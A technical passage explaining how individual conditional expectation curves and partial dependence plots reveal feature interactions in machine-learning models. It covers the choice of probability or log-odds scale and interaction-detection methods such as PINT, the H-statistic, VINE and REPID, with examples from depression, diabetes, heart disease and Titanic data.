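Herbinger and colleagues detect interactions without plots. Their procedure, permutation-based interaction detection (PINT), calculates how much a feature's ICE curves differ in shape. It then shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and repeats the calculation, typically 100 times or more. PINT flags a feature if its curves differ more than they do in 95% of the retrained models. In a simulation with 500 observations and no real effects, it flagged each feature about 5% of the time. When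 two features interacted strongly, it detected them almost every time.

Shuffling the outcomes removes every effect from the data, while the additive model in the lineup keeps the effects that do not involve an interaction. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. PINT can raise too many false alarms when features depend strongly on one another and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect.

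### How misleading crossings arise

Noise produces crossings most easily between cases with similar predictions. Suppose a model predicts scores of 10.0 on cognitive therapy and 10.1 on paroxetine for one patient, and 10.1 and 10.0 for another. The curves cross, so the model contains an interaction, but its size is only 0.2 points. A plot with hundreds of curves can contain thousands of such crossings. The number of crossings is a poor measure of the interaction's strength, so an analyst should look at how far apart the curves are before and after they cross.

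Overfitting can produce larger reversals. With 37 features and 156 patients, some small group defined by two or three features will have done unusually well on one treatment by luck, and a flexible model may learn this as a rule. The lineup guards against this error because the 19 retrained models can overfit just as easily.

Correlated features can make an interaction appear in the wrong feature. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, and added a feature $x_3$ that was nearly a copy of $x_2$. A model trained on these data can use $x_3$ to express part of the interaction, so the curves for $x_3$ may differ in shape even though the simulated outcome includes no interaction with $x_3$. PINT correctly left $x_3$ out in every run.

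At the highest pH values, the falling curves of many low-alcohol wines turned upwards. None of those wines had an actual pH that high, so this part of their curves is extrapolation. Goldstein and colleagues think the network carried over the rising trend from the high-alcohol wines. If two curves cross only where they are extrapolated, the crossing still describes the network, but no actual wine supports it.

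### Did matching patients to treatments help?

Because the depression trial assigned treatment at random, it allows a further check. If the interaction is real, patients who received the treatment that suits them should have ended with lower scores than the others.

DeRubeis and colleagues made this comparison with a regression model for the 154 patients who had final scores. The model allowed treatment to interact with five features: marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder and earlier antidepressant use. For each patient, they trained the model on the other 153 and predicted that patient's score under both treatments. The predicted advantage of the better treatment averaged 4.2 points. The observed difference between patients who had received the treatment predicted to be better for them and those who had not was 1.78 points (p = 0.09). Among the 92 patients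 with a predicted advantage of at least three points, the observed difference was 3.58 points (p = 0.006).

Part of the shortfall from 4.2 to 1.78 is expected. The predicted advantage is the absolute difference between two uncertain predictions, so errors in those predictions raise its average. The average would be above zero even if both treatments worked equally well for everybody. Random errors in the predicted effects also widen the range from −3 to +3 in the ICE plot.

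Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2014), in *Inference for the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine with Software*, estimated that using the same kind of model to choose treatments for future patients would lower the average score by 0.84 points compared with random assignment (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 2.66). This fits the result of DeRubeis and colleagues, because random assignment already gives roughly half of the patients their better treatment. The estimate is well below the three-point threshold. The estimated gain over giving everyone the treatment that did better on average was 0.77 points, and the interval included zero.

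Even these figures may be too favourable. DeRubeis and colleagues chose the five features because earlier analyses of the same trial had found that they interact with treatment. Leaving out one patient at a time does not correct for that choice, and Kapelner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may invalidate their confidence intervals. Nor do the colours in the ICE plot independently confirm the role of marital status, because the BART model was fitted to the same data that had already suggested it.

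Evidence from other patients is mixed. *Predictors of Response to Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* found that patients who were married or living with a partner responded better to online therapy, but it had no medication group, so it could not test the interaction. *A systematic review of predictors and moderators of treatment response* lists four studies of persisting depression in which marital status did not significantly predict or alter the response to treatment. Those studies compared other treatments, so they do not show whether married patients do better on cognitive therapy than on paroxetine.

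## A diabetes classifier: probabilities and log-odds

With a classifier, the analyst can plot either the predicted probability or its log-odds, and the choice affects the shape of the individual curves and the meaning of their average. Goldstein and colleagues chose log-odds for a random forest that predicts diabetes.

The data describe women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. R Documentation's *Diabetes in Pima Indian Women* lists seven features: number of pregnancies, glucose concentration, blood pressure, triceps skin fold thickness, body mass index, age, and a diabetes "pedigree" score. The usual training set is a random sample of 200 of the 532 complete records. Goldstein and colleagues fitted their forest to the other 332 women, of whom 109 had diabetes.

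The forest's out-of-bag error was 22%, or about 73 of the 332 women. This error comes from classifying each woman using only the trees whose random sample of the data left her out. Calling every woman healthy would give an error of 33%, so the forest does learn from the features.

### The curves for skin thickness

The PDP for skin thickness rises. Goldstein and colleagues expected this, because a thick skin fold is a sign of obesity, a major risk factor for diabetes. However, body mass index also measures obesity, and it stays fixed along each ICE curve. The plot therefore shows what the forest predicts for a thicker skin fold at an unchanged body mass index, rather than the effect of obesity.

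The individual curves vary much more than the PDP suggests. Predicted risk hardly changes for many women with thick skin folds but rises steeply for others with similar skin folds. The slopes differ across the whole range of thickness, though least above 30 mm. The steepest curves belong mainly to younger women. Goldstein and colleagues note that the rise in these curves at high thickness is extrapolation, since few dots lie on that part of the curves.

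The flat curves are good evidence of an interaction in the forest because, as with the rising and falling lines in the depression trial, no increasing rescaling can make exactly flat curves parallel to rising ones. The argument is weaker for nearly flat curves, because rescaling can stretch a small change into a large one.

Log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near 0. A rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.08 is a rise of 1.45 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is only 0.24. Younger women tend to start with a low predicted risk, so the log-odds scale may have made their curves steeper. Plotting the same curves in probabilities would show how much of the steepness comes from the scale.

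The curves also fit the data more closely than the 22% error suggests. *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox* (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2026) provides example code for these curves in which every tree votes on every woman. On average, about 63% of the trees were trained on her diagnosis. These trees tend to reproduce it when the skin value is close to her real one, which can bend her curve near its dot.

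### Parallel in log-odds, not in probability

Suppose a model is additive in log-odds, and raising one feature from low to high adds 2 to every patient's log-odds. Two patients start at log-odds of −3 and 0.

| | Log-odds, low | Log-odds, high | Probability, low | Probability, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patient | −3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Medium-risk patient | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Average | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

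The two curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability, where one patient's risk rises by 0.22 and the other's by 0.38, even though the log-odds model contains no interaction. A patient who started at a log-odds of 3 would go from a probability of 0.95 to 0.99, and the curve would look almost flat.

The slopes explain the difference. If $\eta$ is the log-odds and $p$ the probability, then

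$$\frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\eta}{dx}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a probability of 0.05. The same effect in log-odds looks about five times as steep on the probability scale for a patient at 0.5 as for one at 0.05. A derivative ICE plot in probabilities would show this spread of slopes, which an analyst could mistake for a region of interaction in the log-odds.

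If the log-odds rise in a straight line, $\eta = \beta x + h$, each probability curve is part of the same S shape. Since $\beta x + h = \beta(x + h/\beta)$, a higher starting risk only shifts the S to the left. Low-risk patients may show the lower bend, where the curve starts flat and then climbs, and high-risk patients the upper bend, where it climbs and then levels off. A plot with both looks as though it contains two different effects.

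Some of this is unavoidable, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If a feature added 0.22 to everybody's probability, a patient at 0.90 would end at 1.12. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) points out that models built on differences in probability need "purely mathematical" interactions to avoid impossible predictions. Differences in the steepness of probability curves are therefore weak evidence that the feature works differently in different patients. Curves that cross are stronger evidence, because they still cross after any increasing rescaling.

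### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The bottom row of the table contains two possible PDPs. The average log-odds rise from −1.5 to 0.5, a shift of 2, which is the effect on each patient. The average probability rises from 0.27 to 0.57, which in log-odds is a shift of only about 1.3, from −0.98 to 0.30.

Converting the average log-odds back to probabilities doesn't give the average risk either. Average log-odds of −1.5 at the low value and 0.5 at the high value convert to probabilities of 0.18 and 0.62. When half the patients are of each kind, the model's average predicted risks are 0.27 and 0.57.

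Statisticians call this property of log-odds non-collapsibility and know it from clinical trials, where the feature is a treatment. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) proves that when a treatment adds the same positive amount to everyone's log-odds, the log-odds of the averaged probabilities shift by less than that amount. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that the shift is also closer to zero than the individual effect when that effect is negative, as long as other features also affect the outcome.

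The size of the shortfall depends on how much the patients differ. If the feature has slope $\beta$ in every patient's log-odds, the slope of the averaged curve, after conversion to log-odds, is

$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}\right),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the probabilities among the patients at that value of the feature. The formula follows from averaging $p(1-p)$, which gives $\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$. If all patients have the same risk, the variance is zero and nothing is lost.

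*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates this with two equally large groups and a treatment that adds 1 to the log-odds in each. The further apart the groups' untreated risks are, the less the treatment shifts the log-odds of the average risk. Similarly, when the treatment adds 2, the shift is 1.9 if the groups' untreated log-odds are −1 and 0, but only 0.9 if they are −6 and 0.

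A PDP from one program can therefore look weaker than a PDP from another, even for the same model. The ICEbox package converts every prediction to the chosen scale before averaging (in *R/ice.R*), so with the log-odds option its PDP is an average of log-odds. By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* averages probabilities, except when it uses the shortcut for trees. Converting one average into the other requires the individual curves.

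"Centred" also has two meanings in the Pima plot. The curves are centred because each starts at zero. The axis is in centred log-odds, which the package's current code calculates as half the ordinary log-odds, as in Greenwell's formula for two classes. A rise of 1 on such an axis is a rise of 2 in ordinary log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

### Choosing the scale

Probability is the right scale for a patient's actual risk or the expected number of cases in a group. If the model's probabilities are accurate, their average over a group is the expected proportion of cases. The error rate doesn't show whether they are accurate, because a forest can classify 78% of women correctly and still predict a probability of 0.9 for a group in which only 70% have diabetes.

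To study a model's structure, an analyst should use the scale on which the model adds up its parts. For logistic regression and most boosted classifiers, that scale is log-odds. In these models, curves that fan out in probability but are parallel in log-odds need no interaction to explain them. ICEbox also offers a probit scale, which suits models that add up their parts before applying the cumulative normal distribution. A random forest averages the votes of its trees, so log-odds is not a special scale for it. For the Pima forest, it makes sense to look at both probability and log-odds and to trust mainly the patterns that appear on both scales.

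A reader can judge a curve's distance from a decision threshold in either probability or log-odds, because a patient's curve crosses the threshold at the same feature value on both scales. Log-odds are easier to read when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.02, the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 is almost invisible on a probability axis from 0 to 1, but it is 1.1 in log-odds. Both scales require uncentred curves, because centring removes the distance from the threshold.

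On any scale, the PDP is a poor guide to decisions. In the table, the average probability rises above 0.5, but the low-risk patient's probability stays well below it. Only the individual curves show how many patients would change class.

The shortcut for boosted trees creates another problem with thresholds. According to scikit-learn's manual, the shortcut leaves out boosting's starting value for two of the library's boosted models. With the default settings, this shifts the whole curve up or down by a constant without changing its shape. For a boosted classifier trained on the 332 Pima women, the missing constant would be the log-odds of 109 in 332, about −0.72. A plotted value of 0 would mean a log-odds of −0.72, or a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.50.

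### Predictions of exactly 0 or 1

In a forest whose trees vote, a woman gets a probability of 0 if no tree votes for diabetes. The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so ICEbox replaces the 0 with half the smallest positive prediction on any of the curves. It replaces predictions of 1 with the midpoint between 1 and the next highest prediction. These choices are arbitrary, according to a comment in the code.

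The value substituted for 0 can determine the height of a centred curve. Suppose a woman's prediction is 0 at the thinnest skin fold and 0.10 at the thickest. If the smallest positive prediction is one vote among 500 trees, the software replaces 0 with 0.001, and her log-odds rise by 4.7. With one vote among 100 trees and the same two predictions for her, it replaces 0 with 0.005, and her log-odds rise by only 3.1.

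Even when no predicted probability is exactly 0, a forest's log-odds are unstable near probabilities of 0 and 1. In a forest of 500 trees, an increase from 1 vote for diabetes to 5 raises the log-odds by 1.6, while a change of four votes near a probability of 0.5 moves them by about 0.03. Before interpreting a steep log-odds curve that starts at a probability close to 0, an analyst can plot it on the probability scale, or refit the forest with more trees and another random seed.

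### Class labels

If the model returns labels coded as 0 and 1, every ICE curve is flat or moves in steps. At a cut-off of 0.5, the low-risk patient in the table has a flat line at 0, and the medium-risk patient's line jumps from 0 to 1. This looks like the pattern in the Pima plot, even though this model is additive in log-odds. The earlier argument about flat curves does not apply to labels, because labelling gives 0.05 and 0.27 the same value and so is not a strictly increasing rescaling.

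With a continuous feature $x$ and log-odds of $\beta x + h$, each patient's curve of predicted labels steps at $x = -h/\beta$, so patients with different starting risks have steps in different places. Averaging these curves gives the share of patients the model labels positive at each value of $x$. This share can be useful for planning, such as estimating how many patients a clinic would refer, but it is not an average risk. ICEbox stops with an error if a prediction function returns a factor, R's usual format for class labels.

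### More than two classes

With several classes, the analyst has to choose one to plot. r-universe's *Introduction to pdp*, a guide to Greenwell's package, explains that the package plots the first class unless the user names another. R normally puts class names in alphabetical order, so for diabetes tests labelled "neg" and "pos", the default is the probability of a negative test. A feature that raises the risk of diabetes would then have a falling curve.

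The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1, so one class can lose probability only because another gains it. Many classifiers compute a score $s_k$ for each class $k$ and convert the scores to probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

The slope of one class's probability is then

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial x}\right).$$

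*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, states that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all classes.

Suppose the scores of classes A, B and C change with a feature at slopes of 1, 3 and 0 for every case. A case with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a probability-weighted average slope of 2.3. This is above A's slope of 1, so the case's probability of class A falls, with a slope of −0.26. A case with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has a weighted average of 0.5, which is below A's slope, so its probability of class A rises, with a slope of 0.10. The two curves go in opposite directions although none of the scores contains an interaction. This could not happen with two classes, because the probability would be an increasing function of a single additive score.

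Greenwell's centred log-odds remove the effect. Subtracting the average log-probability cancels the denominator and leaves $s_k$ minus the average score. For class A, the slope is $1 - 4/3 = -1/3$ in both cases, so the curves are parallel. But a falling curve on this scale doesn't mean a falling probability, as in the second case. Greenwell plots both scales for a model that classifies 150 iris flowers into three species. The log-odds version has a separate panel for each species.

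### Heart disease plots from 2026

The clinical tutorial *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, from August 2026, plots predicted risk as a probability. Its model is a random forest trained on 1,189 records with 11 features, from five hospital systems. The PDPs show the three most important features: ST slope, type of chest pain, and "oldpeak", a measure of how far part of the electrocardiogram drops during exercise. The ICE plots also include maximum heart rate and highlight one randomly selected patient in red.

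The PDP for oldpeak is lowest at −1, rises slowly, then steeply above 2 mm, and levels off at a probability of about 0.7 beyond 3 mm. The individual curves spread apart around 0, where some are U-shaped and others only rise or only fall. With two classes, no increasing rescaling can turn a U-shaped curve into one that only rises, so these curves are evidence of an interaction in the forest on any such scale.

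The other plots are harder to interpret. For some patients, including the highlighted one, predicted risk jumps between chest pain types 3 and 4. The curves for maximum heart rate generally fall, but at different rates. A logistic regression without interaction terms would also produce curves of different steepness on the probability scale, so the different rates alone don't establish an interaction, although the tutorial treats diverging curves as a sign of one. Plotting the same forest in log-odds would show whether the differences persist.

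The tutorial warns that differences between curves can come from noise, overfitting or limitations of the data rather than from real differences between patients. Noise and overfitting are plausible here because the tutorial trains the forest on all the records, without tuning or testing it. The tutorial advises readers not to draw clinical conclusions from the results. It also advises against using PDPs when features are highly correlated, and recommends staying within the range of the observed data.

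Its last warning is against reading the curve as cause and effect. Chest pain type 4, which has the highest predicted risk, is the code for patients without symptoms. The model predicts a high risk for them because such patients in these records often had heart disease. The curve does not mean that relieving a patient's chest pain would cause heart disease.

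## A Titanic survival classifier: finding which features interact

ICE curves of different shapes show that a feature interacts with something, but not which other feature is responsible or how much of the difference it explains. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) presents a method for finding both and applies it to a classifier that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

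The classifier is a random forest of 500 trees, trained on 891 passengers. It uses nine features: class, sex, age, fare, port of embarkation, two counts of relatives on board, a family-size category computed from those counts, and the title in the passenger's name, such as Mr or Miss. Its balanced accuracy on held-out passengers, the average of its accuracy on survivors and its accuracy on victims, was 0.8.

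The PDP for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. The ICE curves differ in shape, so age interacts with at least one of the other eight features in this forest.

### Colouring the curves by a second feature

The simplest way to look for a feature that interacts with the plotted one is to colour each ICE curve by the value of a second feature. Goldstein and colleagues did this with number of rooms, marital status and alcohol. If curves of similar colour also have similar shapes, the two features may interact.

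*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* gives a clear example with a standard test formula:

$$f = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 - 5x_5.$$

Here $x_1$ interacts only with $x_2$. Colouring the curves for $x_1$ by $x_2$ shows a clear order, from nearly flat curves at low $x_2$ to arches at high $x_2$. Colouring them by $x_4$ shows no order.

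The curves should be centred first, because on uncentred curves the colours also separate when the second feature only shifts the curves up or down, which is not an interaction.

To find which feature interacts with age in the Titanic forest, an analyst would need eight plots, each coloured by a different feature. Herbinger and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that patterns are also harder to see when several features shape the curves at once. A feature can also produce an orderly pattern just because it is correlated with the one that really interacts with age. For example, colouring by passenger title (such as Mr or Mrs) could produce a pattern even if the forest's interaction were with sex, because title separates most men from women.

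### Plotting two features at once

A two-feature PDP varies both features together and averages over the rest:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_j, x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_j, x_k, z_i),$$

where $z_i$ now holds all the features of case $i$ except $x_j$ and $x_k$. The result is usually a heatmap. If the two features don't interact, a given change in age changes the average prediction by the same amount at every fare.

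Weak interactions are hard to see on a heatmap because it also shows each feature's separate effect. Liu and Hiabu's simulation showed that even a flat heatmap doesn't rule out an interaction.

The Titanic forest has nine features, so there are 36 pairs. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) arranges all the heatmaps in a grid, with the ordinary PDPs along the diagonal. When there are too many pairs, the paper's software can show only those with a high interaction score.

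The number of predictions grows with the square of both the number of grid values per feature and the number of features. A single Titanic heatmap with 20 ages and 20 fares takes 356,400 predictions, which is manageable. A fraud-detection data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features has 78,606 pairs of features, so even with five grid values per feature, the direct calculation takes nearly a trillion predictions.

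Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, estimated that scikit-learn would take 35 days to do this for a model of 100 boosted trees. FastPD, Liu and colleagues' method for trees, took 130 seconds after some adaptation. WOODELF++ took 19 seconds without a graphics processor.

Both fast methods exploit the structure of decision trees. Suppose a case reaches a certain leaf, the end of a branch, only if the passenger is male, under 16 and in third class. In the heatmap for age and class, this leaf contributes

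$$\text{leaf value} \times \text{share of passengers who are male}$$

at every grid point where the age is under 16 and the class is third, and nothing elsewhere. The share of men is the same at every grid point, so the algorithm can count it once and reuse it. The shares come from all the cases in the data, which makes the result exact, unlike the shortcut for trees in scikit-learn.

The speed also makes a better grid practical. A tree model's prediction changes only where a feature crosses one of the model's split thresholds, so a grid that includes every threshold captures every change. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, Wettenstein and colleagues needed only 66 such points to draw the exact PDP, whereas a grid of 100 evenly spaced points misplaced some of the jumps.

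These algorithms work only for trees. An analyst can't inspect heatmaps for all 78,606 feature pairs, so they need a score to decide which pairs to look at.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how far a two-feature PDP departs from the sum of the two single PDPs. After shifting all three so that they average zero over the data, it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathrm{PD}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}.$$

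A value of 0 means that the joint effect is purely additive, and a value of 1 that it consists entirely of interaction.

The denominator contains the features' separate effects, known as main effects, so these can change the score even when the interaction stays the same. In the REPID study, Herbinger and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated cases and the rule

$$Y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_2x_3 + \varepsilon.$$

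All four features are uniform between −1 and 1, and $x_2$ interacts equally strongly with $x_1$ and $x_3$. Write $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\beta_{12}$ for the coefficient of their product. If the features are independent, the H-statistic for this pair works out to

$$H_{12}^2 = \frac{\beta_{12}^2}{3\beta_1^2 + 3\beta_2^2 + \beta_{12}^2}.$$

With all coefficients equal to 1, the score is 1/7, or 0.14. Cutting $\beta_1$ to 0.1 raises it to 0.25, although the interaction has not changed. If all four main effects are 0.1 and $\beta_{12}$ is 2, the score is 0.99 for $x_1$ and 0.94 for $x_3$. The two interactions look almost equally strong, although the first has twice the coefficient of the second. The simulations, repeated 30 times with a correctly specified linear model, showed both distortions.

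Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ also distorts the score, because it adds the term $2\beta_1\beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)$ to the denominator. At a correlation of 0.9 and with all coefficients back at 1, $H_{12}^2$ falls to about 0.07, half its original value. A strong negative correlation would raise it.

The H-statistic can miss a real interaction when one of the features involved has a large main effect, as it usually did in a more complex simulation with ten features. In that simulation, it also gave fairly high scores to a feature that had no effect on the outcome, especially when the model was a support vector machine, which fits smooth curved surfaces to the data.

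Inglis and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping the denominator. They take the square root of the average squared difference in the numerator, which gives an interaction strength in the units of the prediction (log-odds for a two-class classifier). In the simulation with the doubled interaction, this version would give 0.67 for $x_1$ and 0.33 for $x_3$, the correct ratio. It can still be misleadingly high when features are correlated, because the PDPs are then computed partly from unrealistic combinations of feature values.

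The H-statistic is also slow to compute. It evaluates the two-feature PDP at every passenger's own values, which takes 793,881 predictions per pair of features for the 891 passengers. Using a random sample of passengers is faster but makes the estimate noisier.

### Clustering the curves

A high H-statistic for age and sex would not show how the effect of age differs between men and women. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) proposed a method that starts from the shapes of the ICE curves and then looks for the second feature.

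1. Cluster the ICE curves so that curves with similar slopes are together.
2. For each cluster, find the single split on one feature that best separates its members from all other cases.
3. Merge clusters whose splits use the same feature and direction and almost the same threshold.

The plot then shows one average curve per cluster, labelled with its split. Britton applied this to a model of hourly bike rentals. The PDP for hour of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but one VINE cluster, labelled as weekends and holidays, had much weaker peaks.

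VINE can also expose an unrealistic region. For the month feature, an early version showed unusually low predictions for spring cases from July to December. No real case can be both in spring and in December, so this part of the curves is extrapolation. Britton suggests dropping either month or season, or checking incoming data for impossible combinations.

Britton tested the labels by comparing them with the H-statistic on three data sets. Between 60% and 66% of the labels used one of the three highest-scoring features, while 23% to 30% would be expected by chance. This is encouraging, but the H-statistic is a flawed standard.

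A more basic weakness is that VINE forms the clusters without considering whether a simple rule can describe them. A case may match the labels of two clusters, or of none. The user must also choose the number of clusters. In a simulation in the REPID study, VINE with two clusters separated the curves well by the feature with the strongest interaction. When VINE started with five clusters, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of clearly different shapes.

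### How REPID splits the cases

REPID finds only groups that a simple rule can describe. It builds a decision tree whose splits put together cases with similarly shaped ICE curves.

Each curve is first centred by subtracting its own average over the $m$ grid values, rather than its value at a reference point:

$$\tilde f^{(i)}(x) = f^{(i)}(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f^{(i)}(x_k).$$

For a group of cases $G$, let $\bar f_G(x)$ be the average of these centred curves. The loss at one grid value, and its total over the grid, are

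$$L(G, x) = \sum_{i \in G}\left(\tilde f^{(i)}(x) - \bar f_G(x)\right)^2, \qquad R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} L(G, x_k).$$

In an additive model all the centred curves coincide, so $R(G)$ is zero. Anything above zero comes from interactions with the chosen feature.

The algorithm tries every threshold $t$ on every other feature $x_j$ and chooses the split that minimises

$$R(G_{x_j \le t}) + R(G_{x_j > t}).$$

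It then splits each of the two groups in the same way.

For example, the curves of the three invented patients from the beginning have a total loss of 0.054. A split that separates patient C from A and B reduces the loss to zero, because A and B have the same centred curve. A split that separates A from B and C would reduce it by only a quarter.

The importance of a split is the loss it removes as a share of the loss before any splitting:

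$$\text{importance} = \frac{R(G) - R(G_{\text{left}}) - R(G_{\text{right}})}{R(\text{all cases})}.$$

A feature's interaction strength is the sum of the importances of all the splits on that feature. The strengths of all the features add up to the share of the variation between curves that the tree explains.

Herbinger and colleagues checked this on 500 simulated cases in which the slope of $x_2$ depends strongly on $x_3$ and more weakly on $x_1$. Under the simulation rule, $x_3$ accounts for 80% of the variance in the slopes and $x_1$ for 20%. REPID gave 83.5% for $x_3$ and 14% for $x_1$ when applied to a random forest trained on these data, and no other feature appeared in REPID's tree.

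They also compared REPID with three other scores on the simulations that distort the H-statistic. One is an index from *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, which measures how much the strength of one feature's PDP changes as the other feature changes. Another sums interaction values from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. The table shows how each score ranked the interaction of $x_1$ with $x_2$ relative to that of $x_3$ with $x_2$.

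| Change to the simulation | Correct ranking of $x_1$ | REPID | H-statistic | PDP index | SHAP index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of $x_1$ cut to 0.1 | equal | equal | higher | lower | equal |
| All main effects cut to 0.1, $x_1x_2$ doubled | higher | higher | equal | higher | higher |
| Correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | equal | equal | lower | equal | higher |

Only REPID was right in all three rows. Main effects don't change its result because centring the ICE curves removes the other features' main effects, and subtracting the group average removes the chosen feature's main effect.

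### Who is behind the age curve

For the Titanic forest, Herbinger and colleagues used 20 ages, allowed up to three levels of splits and required at least 30 passengers in each group. The interaction strengths with age were:

| Feature | Interaction strength |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.28 |
| Class | 0.17 |
| Fare | 0.13 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.64 |

The tree therefore explains 64% of the variation between the centred curves. The other 36% is variation within the groups, so a group's average curve does not fit all of its members.

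Predicted survival was higher for women than for men at every age. For women in first or second class, or with an expensive ticket, it was high at every age and rose slightly until about 30. For women in third class with a cheap ticket, it fell with age. For males in second and third class, it dropped steeply from birth to between 20 and 30, and the forest's prediction for young boys was several times its prediction for grown men.

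The falling part of the PDP therefore describes the better-off women poorly. Their curves rise slightly with age while those of the poorer men fall, so the forest would not be additive in age on the log-odds scale either. The four strengths could still change on that scale, because they describe curves in probabilities.

The title feature also creates unrealistic inputs, because the calculation changes a passenger's age but not his title. A man whose age is set to 5 is still a "Mr", and a boy whose age is set to 60 is still a "Master", a title for boys. The left end of the curves for men is therefore based largely on five-year-olds titled "Mr", a combination absent from the training data. Refitting the forest without the title would show how much of the steep drop depends on this combination.

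REPID's ranking can also differ from what a coloured plot suggests. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to a support vector machine trained on the same 332 Pima women as Goldstein and colleagues' forest. The PDP for skin thickness was flat for this model, and skin thickness interacted most strongly with glucose concentration (0.29), followed by age (0.09). Goldstein and colleagues had linked their steepest curves to younger women. The models differ, so the results don't conflict, but a plot coloured only by age could not have shown glucose's role.

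### Limits of REPID

Correlation between the chosen feature and the others does not affect how REPID chooses its splits, because REPID compares all the curves at the same grid value. The curves can still be unrealistic, because REPID uses the forest's predictions for invented passengers without checking whether such passengers are realistic.

Correlation among the other features can affect the splits. Title and sex carry much of the same information, so part of the 0.28 for sex may be due to title.

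Decision trees are also unstable, since a small change in the data can change a split and everything below it. In the simulation with ten features, Herbinger and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 30 times with four kinds of model. The first split always used the same feature. Lower splits varied more. With boosted trees, the feature chosen most often for one of the second-level splits was used in only 63% of the runs. Some of this variation may come from the models, which were fitted to new data each time and may not have learned the same interactions.

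The user decides when REPID stops splitting by limiting depth and group size and by choosing a setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. REPID splits a group only if the new split's importance is at least $\gamma$ times that of the split above it. The Titanic analysis used $\gamma = 0.2$. In the simulations, weak interactions were harder to detect at this value than at 0.1 or 0.15, but lower values produce more groups and a plot that is harder to read.

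The algorithm can also miss some interactions of three features because it chooses each split without considering later ones. Suppose the slope for age were 1 when two other features have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. Splitting on either feature alone would leave equal numbers of rising and falling curves in both groups, so neither split would seem useful, even though splitting on both features would separate the rising curves from the falling ones completely.

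REPID's interaction strengths are shares of a total, so they can be large even when the total is tiny. For a feature that hardly affects the predictions, REPID sometimes reported sizeable interactions that were only noise. An analyst should check how far apart the curves are before reading the percentages. REPID also doesn't test whether an interaction exists outside the model, which requires a procedure such as the lineup or PINT.

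### Several features at once

REPID builds a separate tree for every feature. The groups for age may differ from those for fare, and a reader who wants to understand both has to keep two sets of groups in mind. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues presented in the same paper as PINT, finds one set of groups for several features. It adds up the losses of all the chosen features and looks for the split that reduces the sum most:

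$$\sum_{j \in S}\left[R_j(G_{\text{left}}) + R_j(G_{\text{right}})\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features. With a single feature in $S$ and all the others available for splitting, GADGET becomes REPID.

In a simulation with 500 cases, the slope of $x_1$ was 3 when $x_3$ was above 0 and −3 otherwise. For a neural network trained on these cases, GADGET made one split, near $x_3 = 0$, which removed almost all the differences in shape for all three features. Inside each group, one curve per feature was enough to describe the network. Because all features share the same groups, the best split for the sum across features may not be the best one for any single feature.

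REPID always uses ICE curves, whereas GADGET also works with other effect curves, including accumulated local effects, which avoid most of the unrealistic combinations.

The user still has to choose which features to put in $S$. PINT can help, and so can the scores from *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, published in December 2025. The paper computes the average and spread of the ICE curves' standard deviations, as well as the correlation between each ICE curve and the PDP. If these correlations vary widely, the feature's effect changes shape from case to case. In the test formula with the sine, the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.11 for the two interacting features and zero for the other three.

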